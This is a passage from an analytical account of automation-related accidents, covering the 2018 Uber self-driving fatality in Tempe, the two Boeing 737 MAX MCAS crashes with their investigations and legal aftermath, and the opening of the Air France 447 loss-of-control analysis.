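The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Her blood had tested positive for methamphetamine.

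In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. The NTSB accepts that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines. Uber gave Vasquez such a machine to monitor, removed her colleague and did little to check on her. In Green's view, these conditions caused her inattention, and investigators should have traced the cause back to Uber.

Green suspects that investigators name as the cause whoever was closest to the accident in time and place. He cites a 2009 review by Holden of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, which found that the agency had named a person as the cause in 26. He also points out that applying this rule only to Vasquez would be inconsistent, because Herzberg and the software were just as close to the collision. The NTSB says its investigations do not assign blame, but Green expects many readers to take "probable cause" as blame.

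He also objects to the term complacency as circular, because investigators infer the mental state from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. The objection is fair but matters less in this case, because the camera had recorded more than half an hour of behaviour before the collision. Investigators did not need the crash to know that Vasquez was not monitoring the car properly.

In the video, Vasquez repeatedly looks away from the road. This also differs from a vigilance decrement, in which a person who is still keeping watch becomes worse at detecting rare signals. If the NTSB is right about the phone, she chose to play a television programme before that evening's monotony could have affected her, because it started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Green writes that nobody could watch the same road with full attention for 73 laps. That may well be true, but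 occasional lapses while sincerely trying to watch are different from playing a programme for the whole trip. Beltran told Wired that Vasquez's conduct was far worse than his own.

Months of uneventful driving can still explain why such a choice seemed safe. In a statement accompanying the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked why anyone would do this and pointed to her 73 successful trips. Uber had already caught 18 people using phones. In 2013, Google had ended a trial with its own employees within weeks, after they typed, slept and curled their eyelashes while their cars drove. A company that relied on hundreds of drivers to watch such a system should have expected some of them to be inattentive at any given moment, even though inattention was not inevitable for any one driver.

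Green also makes the much stronger claim that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He argues that very few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been looking ahead. The light was poor, she wore dark clothes, she approached from the side, and nobody would have expected her there. Supervising the automation would also have slowed their reactions.

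The NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds describes an attentive driver and doesn't account for the effects of supervising a machine. The police visibility test is also weak evidence. An officer in the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. The Tempe police chief first said the collision would have been hard to avoid in any mode, but the department later judged it "entirely avoidable".

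However, the evidence does not show that looking away made no difference. NTSB investigators visited the site at night and found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. Nothing blocked the view from the moment the radar detected her. Green writes that "many or most" ordinary drivers would have hit her, which implies that some would not. By looking down, Vasquez lost whatever chance she had of avoiding Herzberg. Even if she could not have stopped in time, she also lost the chance to brake late and hit Herzberg at a lower speed, which might have mattered.

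Green also says that the car violated a basic expectation of Level 3 automation by not issuing a takeover request in time. But Uber had not given Vasquez the role of a Level 3 user. The NTSB described the system as intended for Level 4, and Uber's procedures gave her the duties of a Level 2 driver. Hearing alerts on other occasions may have led drivers to expect one whenever they had to take over, but investigators did not test this.

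Vasquez's inattention probably helped cause the death. Uber's decisions matter more for preventing another one, because the company could change the staffing, software and supervision of its whole fleet, while Vasquez could affect only the car she was in. A replacement driver would have had the same long loops, delayed warning and unwatched camera.

### The legal outcome

Prosecutors treated the company and the driver differently. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the question of Uber's liability to Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019, before the NTSB had published its conclusions, the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation (KQED, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, 2019). Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, reaching the first settlement ten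 days after the crash.

In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Street safety advocates objected that her employer, the car's designers and the road's designers were not also charged, according to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

The case ended in July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame and that a crash was bound to happen eventually with nobody else in the car.

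Vasquez's main duty was to watch the road, but Uber had also given her a second job, on the tablet, that sometimes required her to look away. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the staff. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

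Several of the changes made the car less dependent on the safety driver. Uber removed action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, begun braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in the crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a hazard they had not thought of.

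Uber also put a second person back in the car to handle the tablet and help watch the road. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and gave drivers more training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The company created its first separate safety department and began building a formal system for managing risk, which it expected to finish in four to five years.

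The NTSB judged that adding the second person and the live monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. The camera would very probably have caught someone looking down for a third of a trip. It is less suited to catching a driver who faces forward while thinking about something else, because it measures only where the driver is looking. The second person helps with that, but both people sit through the same uneventful laps and may well stop expecting trouble at about the same time.

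## Accident investigation: 737 MAX crews who were not told about MCAS

Uber's safety driver could have seen the danger by looking at the road. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were paying attention and could feel the nose going down, but their manuals did not mention MCAS, the software pushing it down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Between the two crashes, regulators told pilots how to stop the software, so the second flight gives some idea of how much those instructions helped.

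### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. On the 737 the whole surface pivots, and its angle sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. If the stabilizer moves too far nose-down, a pilot can still hold the aircraft level by pulling back on the control column, but must keep pulling until someone corrects the trim. An electric motor moves the stabilizer in response to thumb switches on the control wheels or commands from automatic systems. Pilots can also move it by hand with a large wheel beside the thrust levers. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units from 0 to about 17, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

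The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. This angle is the angle of attack, and a wing that exceeds a certain angle stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter the tendency by trimming the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on flight 610, describe the original version. It worked like this:

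1. MCAS was available only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.
2. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, which depended on the aircraft's speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction. It took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.
3. If a pilot pressed the thumb switches, MCAS stopped and the stabilizer followed the pilot's command.
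4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again if the angle still seemed too high.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the thumb switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim, so the software treated any high angle of attack that remained as a new event. This made sense if the angle really was high. But if a broken sensor was stuck on a high reading, MCAS would start again after every correction, and a pilot who reversed slightly less trim than MCAS had applied would end up further nose-down each time.

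How far MCAS moved the stabilizer each time depended on speed and angle of attack. At low speed it could move the stabilizer up to about 2.5 degrees at a time, roughly four times the limit in Boeing's original design. The first activation on flight 610 lasted ten seconds and moved the stabilizer 2.3 degrees, or 2.3 units on the cockpit scale.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted any automatic nose-down trim. But MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

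The crew could stop MCAS for good with either of two cutout switches near the thrust levers. Each switch cut power to the trim motor, but this also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots could trim only with the hand wheel. Earlier 737s had a switch that cut off automatic trim alone.

### How MCAS was left out of training

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. Airlines that already flew the older 737 would save money if their pilots needed little new training. An FAA unit, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided what level of training the pilots needed, on a scale from A to E. Level B generally meant a few hours on a computer or tablet, while Level D meant training in a full flight simulator. One of Boeing's stated aims for the MAX was that these pilots would need no more than Level B training.

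In June 2015, Boeing employees told this group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that test pilots fly to show that an aircraft meets the rules. Passenger flights would not normally include one. This account comes from a Justice Department (2021) statement of facts, which Boeing accepted as true when it settled a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States.

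In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve how the aircraft handled near a stall. MCAS had worked between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound, but the new version worked from about 0.2. It now covered nearly all the speeds at which the aircraft flew, including those in the minutes after takeoff. Boeing told the FAA staff checking whether the aircraft met safety standards, but not the group that set training. In August that group provisionally chose Level B, still believing that MCAS was for wind-up turns.

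Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered that MCAS now operated at low speed when it activated during a simulator session on 15 November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. It may have been an honest mistake until then, but neither man corrected it. A week later the chief technical pilot asked the FAA group to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, on the grounds that it operated outside normal flight, and repeated the request in January 2017. The group's report, published that July, specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Pilots' manuals and training materials also left it out.

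Boeing staff wanted to play down MCAS even before these messages. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes a 2013 plan to present MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system. Boeing staff worried that calling it new would bring more certification and training work. The committee also criticised production pressure at Boeing and found that the FAA had failed in its oversight. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules needed repair.

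Boeing admitted that two of its employees deceived the FAA about MCAS to protect the Level B decision, but its admissions do not show what training the FAA would otherwise have required, or whether that training would have saved either aircraft.

### Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, an engineer replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. A different crew flew the aircraft that night with the same fault and landed safely.

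Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning. As the nose wheel left the runway, a false sensor reading set off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that noisily shakes the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The aircraft was not close to stalling, but the shaker ran for most of the flight. The false reading also corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays, which triggered alerts that the two pilots' instruments disagreed. At one point the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The first officer asked the air traffic controller how high they were.

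These warnings indicated a problem with airspeed, and the captain called for the actions pilots must memorize for unreliable airspeed, but got no response. About two and a half minutes later, he asked for the written checklist. The first officer took 72 seconds to find it and at one point told the captain that it did not exist. The checklist was the right one for the warnings, but it contained no steps for stopping MCAS.

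MCAS first activated when the flaps came up, two minutes into the flight. Eight seconds after they were fully up, the captain asked for them to be extended again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, and for almost two minutes the automatic trim made only brief movements. The crew then retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed. They had apparently not realised that extending the flaps had stopped it. Pilots who knew that MCAS needed retracted flaps would have had a very good reason to leave them out. This sequence is the best evidence from the flight that the missing knowledge mattered.

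Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain used his thumb switches after each activation and generally kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the first officer read the checklist and answered controllers, who gave the aircraft seven new headings in about five minutes. He had told them about a flight control problem, but the crew had not declared an emergency. The captain asked an engineer travelling as a passenger to come into the cockpit and look at what was happening.

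At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. KNKT reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorder.

| Local time | Trim movement | Trim afterwards, in units | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds nose-down | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, 1 second nose-up | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, about 3 seconds nose-down, then first officer, 1 second nose-up | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
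| 6:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds nose-up | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds nose-down | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds nose-up | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds nose-down | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 6:31:46 | First officer, 2 seconds nose-up | | |
| 6:31:53 | MCAS, until the recording ends | | |

The first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10 seconds in total, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for more than 20. He said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was busy arranging an altitude with the controller, told him it was OK. The investigators' account does not mention the captain explaining how much he had been trimming. He may not have thought to explain it, since he had no name for what he was correcting.

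The first officer had 5,174 flying hours, but instructors had noted in his training record that he had trouble flying by hand and, once, identifying the right checklist. The captain had passed all his checks.

The MAX should also have displayed a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The message did not mention MCAS or require any action from the crew, but it could have alerted them, and the engineers who worked on the aircraft after its previous flight, that the various warnings might have a single source.

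KNKT concluded that the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio traffic all made the aircraft harder to control, and that the design and certification of MCAS were inadequate.

### The November 2018 directive

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to add a warning to the MAX flight manual that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. The revision also listed signs that might accompany it, including a stick shaker on one side only and disagreement between the speed or altitude displays. Crews were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which meant holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot, moving the cutout switches and then trimming by hand.

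The directive thus linked the false warnings to the stabilizer, which nobody had done for the crew of flight 610. It did not name MCAS, but Boeing did three days later in a message to airlines. The directive also noted that pilots could use the thumb switches to relieve the force on the column before using the cutout switches, but it did not require this step, which proved important on flight 302.

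### Ethiopian 302

Shortly after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started and the speed and altitude readings diverged, as they had on flight 610. The captain managed to engage the autopilot, which kept MCAS inactive for about half a minute. Then the autopilot disengaged with the flaps up, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds.

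According to the NTSB, which drew on Ethiopia's preliminary report, the captain began to correct the trim about three seconds later but corrected it only partly. MCAS activated again five seconds after that. The captain fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The first officer then called for the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the switches went to cutout about 40 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. MCAS sent another nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move.

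The crew had diagnosed the problem correctly, with the control column shaking and several alarms active, and had taken the central step in the procedure. But the cutout switches stop the stabilizer without returning it to its earlier position. It was at about 4.6 units when MCAS first activated, and the crew stopped it at about 2.3. Both pilots had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up.

The next step was to turn the hand wheel. The crew never reduced the engines from takeoff power, and by then the aircraft had accelerated beyond its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The wheel was hard to turn because the force of the air on the stabilizer grows roughly with the square of the speed. The pilots made it even harder to turn by pulling on the column, which deflected the elevators, the hinged panels behind the stabilizer, and added to the load on the mechanism the wheel had to move. The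 first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

For about two and a half minutes the pilots held the aircraft up by force. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two very short nose-up commands from the thumb switches, so the trim motor almost certainly had power again. The crew had probably moved the cutout switches back to regain electric trim. If so, their aim was reasonable, and holding the thumb switches longer might have brought the aircraft back into trim. Five seconds after the two commands, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

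Flight 302 is an imperfect test of how much knowledge can help, because it is unclear how well the pilots had absorbed the directive, and the first officer had only 361 flying hours. But they did know which switches to use. They lacked the time to restore the trim and bring the speed under control first. Forty seconds is little time to distinguish a stabilizer fault from several false warnings, yet by then the remedy had become much less effective. Every further second at takeoff power made the hand wheel harder to turn, so an extra ten seconds at the start would have helped the pilots far more than the two and a half minutes that followed.

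### The dispute over airmanship

In September 2019 the journalist and pilot William Langewiesche argued in the New York Times Magazine that both crashes were failures of airmanship, by which he meant a pilot's feel for flying as well as technical skill. He accepted that Boeing had made serious mistakes, but thought competent pilots would have recognised that the trim was running away, slowed down and switched it off, whatever the cause. He put much of the blame on airlines that had grown quickly and trained their pilots to follow procedures without giving them a deeper ability to fly.

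Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, replied in a letter to the magazine that the emergencies had not looked like a classic runaway stabilizer, because they began as confusing problems with speed and altitude. He had earlier told Congress that he had flown recreations of the accidents in a simulator. Even though he knew what was coming, he said, he could see how the crews had run out of time and altitude.

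The recordings support Sullenberger's view that the failure was hard to recognize. In a classic runaway the stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS stopped each time a pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. Other automatic systems on the 737 also move the trim in normal flight, so movement alone was not a clear sign of failure. The NTSB found that none of the crews, including the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before the crash, had responded as Boeing assumed when it assessed the danger.

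Langewiesche's argument about speed is stronger. Pilots did not need to know about MCAS to see that an aircraft flying too fast at takeoff power needed less power, and slowing down would have made the manual trim wheel easier to turn.

The argument resumed when Ethiopia published its final report on flight 302 in December 2022. Ethiopian investigators concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by the false sensor reading. The NTSB and the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, had both taken part in the investigation and agreed that MCAS had played a central role, but they objected that the report included too little about the crew. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of the electric trim and their management of engine power, and it faulted the airline for not preparing crews to apply the November directive.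 The BEA noted that, before MCAS first activated, the crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed, and the captain had persisted in trying to engage the autopilot.

The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought the aircraft had struck an object, most likely a bird.

Each party had some stake in the findings. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country where the aircraft was built and certified. But in 2019 the NTSB had criticised the assumptions behind the certification, and its points about trim and engine power are based on recorded data.

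A better crew could probably have saved flight 302, and perhaps flight 610, but that does little to defend Boeing's reliance on pilots as the backup. Boeing was selling the MAX to airlines all over the world, and any of their crews might have had to deal with a failed sensor a minute after takeoff. A safeguard that needs an unusually good crew will fail on some of those flights. If Langewiesche's complaint about training is right, relying on pilots is even harder to justify, because Boeing knew who its customers were.

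### The criminal case

Under the January 2021 agreement, prosecutors deferred the conspiracy charge and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors also tried one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, for fraud. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had kept the changes to MCAS from him. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, but Boeing's admissions still stand.

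Prosecutors revived the charge against Boeing in May 2024, when they decided that the company had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which the court rejected that December. In May 2025 they signed a new agreement under which the government would not prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures.

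The judge, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to refuse (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the victims' families appealed. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their claim that prosecutors had misled them and held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing faces no criminal charge over the crashes, but prosecutors can file the charge again if the company breaches the 2025 agreement.

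The Fifth Circuit, in its summary of the facts, attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This explanation fits flight 610 much better than flight 302.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than a small amount. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, so a stuck sensor can no longer produce the five-second cycle. Boeing also limited MCAS's total effect so that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone. A crew in the position of flight 302 would therefore not need the hand wheel to keep the nose up. All MAX aircraft now show a message when the sensors disagree.

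Boeing had spent years trying to avoid simulator training, but in January 2020 it recommended it for all MAX pilots, and the FAA later required it. Pilots now learn what MCAS does and see it activate. They practise for a runaway stabilizer, including turning the trim wheel by hand, and for a false angle-of-attack reading during takeoff that makes the airspeed unreliable. The FAA also rewrote several emergency checklists. European regulators, who cleared the aircraft in January 2021, went a little further and allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, so it would not distract them for the rest of the flight.

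## Accident investigation: Air France 447 and the sudden loss of the autopilot

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to fly by hand when the automation stopped, although the aircraft's engines and controls still worked. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, software kept moving the stabilizer when the pilots needed it to stop. Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. In the early hours of 1 June, over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

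Searchers found the wreckage almost two years later, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and recovered both flight recorders. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the fullest account of the recorders' data.

### What one icing event took away

An aircraft measures its speed through the air with pitot probes, small tubes that face forwards. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds the pressure of the air around it. The A330 has three probes, each connected to its own computer, so its systems can discard one reading that differs from the other two.

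This arrangement protects against one broken probe, but not against weather that affects all three. High cloud can contain so many ice crystals that they collect inside a probe faster than its heater can melt them. No ice builds up on the outside, and the blockage usually clears within a minute or two. On flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked all three probes within about four seconds, which is called a common-cause failure.

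Several of the pilots' aids depended on airspeed readings that agreed.

| Aid | What it normally did | What happened on flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Held height and heading | Disconnected |
| Autothrust | Adjusted engine power to hold the chosen speed | Disconnected, leaving the power fixed until a pilot moved the levers |
| Stall protection | Kept the angle of attack below the stall | Stopped working for the rest of the flight |
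| Flight director | Showed, with two bars on the main display, how to move the nose and wings to follow the chosen path | Disappeared and came back several times |
| Speed limits | Marked the lowest and highest safe speeds on the display | Disappeared |

The stall protection was part of the A330's flight control software. Pilots steer the aircraft with sidesticks that send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the airspeed readings, they switched to alternate law, which does not have this protection. Pilots get a warning instead, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket. The version of alternate law on flight 447 also changed how the aircraft responded to sideways stick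 movements, but its response to forward and backward movements stayed much the same.

The ice had a less obvious effect on the altimeters. The A330's computers calculate altitude from air pressure, which they correct using airspeed. When the speed readings fell, the displayed altitude dropped by about 300 feet, although the aircraft had not descended that far.

Even so, the pilots needed to do very little to fly the aircraft. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so without any pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left while its height and nose angle changed little. Under Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots were to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, then set a known nose angle and engine power. Those settings give a safe speed even when the pilots have no reliable airspeed reading.

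### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit to rest. The copilot flying the aircraft from the right-hand seat was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The copilot who had taken the captain's seat was 37, with more than twice as many hours in total and over five times as many on this type of aircraft. The captain had implied that the younger man was in charge, but had not said so in front of both of them. The captain also left no instructions for crossing the belt of storms ahead, which had been worrying the younger copilot.

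| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet; aircraft rolls 8° to the right | Pilot flying takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | First stall warning, in two short bursts | Other copilot asks what it is |
| 2:10:16 | Nose rising to 11° | Other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:27 | Climbing fast towards 37,000 feet | Other copilot tells the pilot flying to go back down; he lowers the nose, but not enough |
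| 2:10:36 | Left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, a loss of about 50 | |
| 2:10:51 | Second stall warning begins, at about 37,500 feet | Pilot flying sets full power and pulls the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | Pilot flying keeps pulling |
| 2:11:42 | Falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute; stall warning stops | Captain returns |
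| About 2:12:17 | Stall warning soon comes back | Pilot flying lowers the nose |
| 2:14:17 | Ground proximity warning | |
| 2:14:28 | Impact | |

An airliner near its maximum height has little spare engine power, so it can climb quickly only by losing speed. Flight 447 climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, it had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which it could fly safely.

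By then the original fault had nearly cleared. The aircraft was already stalling, but for roughly half a minute after 2:11:06 the crew had three speed displays that agreed. The automatic trim was still working, and it moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up as the pilot flying held the stick back. Unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, which trimmed against the pilots, the trim on flight 447 followed the pilot's inputs and so reinforced his mistake.

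At 2:11:37 the other copilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain came in five seconds later. The copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not seen the climb, and the aircraft was passing through about the height at which he had left it, so he could tell little from the altimeter about what had happened. He did not identify the stall either. By about 2:12 the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA thought that only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

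### What the crew saw and heard

The flight control computers had a check designed to detect the blockage of several probes, and it worked. But the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It did not show that the airspeed readings disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. The other copilot read the messages aloud in no clear order while the aircraft climbed. He had been trained to look to that screen for a diagnosis once the flight path was under control. The computers had the information the crew needed but did not display it, which is the kind of missing feedback Norman had complained about.

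The altitude alert, a continuous tone, made it harder for the pilots to think. It was correct, because the aircraft had left its assigned altitude, and it sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the loss of the autopilot and the second stall warning. Either pilot could have silenced it by pressing an unlit button. One of them pressed the lit button next to it, perhaps to stop the noise, but the tone continued.

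The flight director may have done more harm. After a fault clears, pilots have to press a button to get the autopilot back, but the flight director's bars return by themselves as soon as two speed readings agree. When they returned at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, so the pilot's mistake had become part of the guidance on his display. From 2:10:42 the target was 1,400 feet a minute. According to the BEA's reconstruction, the bars first indicated a lower nose than he was holding and later a higher one, including in the seconds before the second stall warning. Investigators thought he probably tried to follow them. The bars may help to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick, but not why he started, because they did not show a climb until about 20 seconds after he took control.

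Ice also cut short the first stall warning. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on speed, and when all three speed readings were falsely low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The first warning lasted less than a second, when the BEA calculated that it should have lasted about five. The fault that removed the stall protection also weakened the warning meant to replace it, and a warning that stops almost immediately is easy to dismiss as false.

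The second stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped because the aircraft had become too slow. When all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. Airbus designed it this way to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow. But when the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. A pilot judging by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

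This flaw must have confused the captain, who arrived just as the warning became intermittent. It did not contribute to the entry into the stall, because the warning had sounded correctly for most of a minute before it began to cut out.

The A330 did not show the pilots its angle of attack. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder and harder to keep slowing towards a stall. The A330 in alternate law did not require this, so the stick gave the pilot less sense of the falling speed. The other copilot could not easily see his colleague's sidestick inputs, and it was dark outside. He worked out from the instruments that they were climbing and told the pilot flying to descend. When the nose came down a little, he went back to looking for the fault. He then switched the right-hand display to another source of speed data, apparently to help his colleague. The original source was about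 to recover and the new one was still wrong, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

### Startle, surprise and the persistent pull

Startle is a brief involuntary reflex to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is the mental response to an event that does not fit what a person expected, and it can last much longer. The BEA's explanation relies heavily on both, often without distinguishing between them.

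Little changes quickly in cruise, and the copilots were thinking about the weather when an alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot flying had been anxious about the storms and had suggested several times that they climb above the cloud, but the captain had preferred to wait. The BEA attributed the size of the flying pilot's first nose-up input to startle and emotional shock, made worse by lack of practice and an unfamiliar control law. He may also have pulled up because the nose had just dropped by two degrees in the turbulence and his display showed a loss of about 300 feet, most of it false.

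So the first few seconds are fairly easy to understand. Investigators acknowledged that this was not true of what followed, because the pilot kept making nose-up inputs long after the first shock. They offered several possible reasons:

- He was concentrating on the roll, the speed or the fault messages.
- He was carrying out, more or less consciously, his earlier plan to climb.
- The clear sky above attracted him, since the aircraft was near the edge of the cloud layer.
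- He was too busy trying to understand the situation to control the aircraft properly.
- Turbulence disguised the effect of his inputs.

Investigators were reasonably certain that the pilot's seating position did not cause his steep pull on the stick. They also checked whether he tended to pull back by accident when moving the stick sideways, and found no sign of it in the control check he had made before takeoff. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012), a retelling of the report for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, describes the pull as inadvertent, made while he was levelling the wings. The BEA did not decide whether he meant to do it. He never said what he was trying to do, and when his colleague told him to descend, he agreed but kept climbing.

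Startle is too brief to explain nose-up inputs that continued, with interruptions, for minutes. Surprise can last that long, but it explains a pilot's confusion much better than it explains why he pulls back on the stick instead of pushing it forward.

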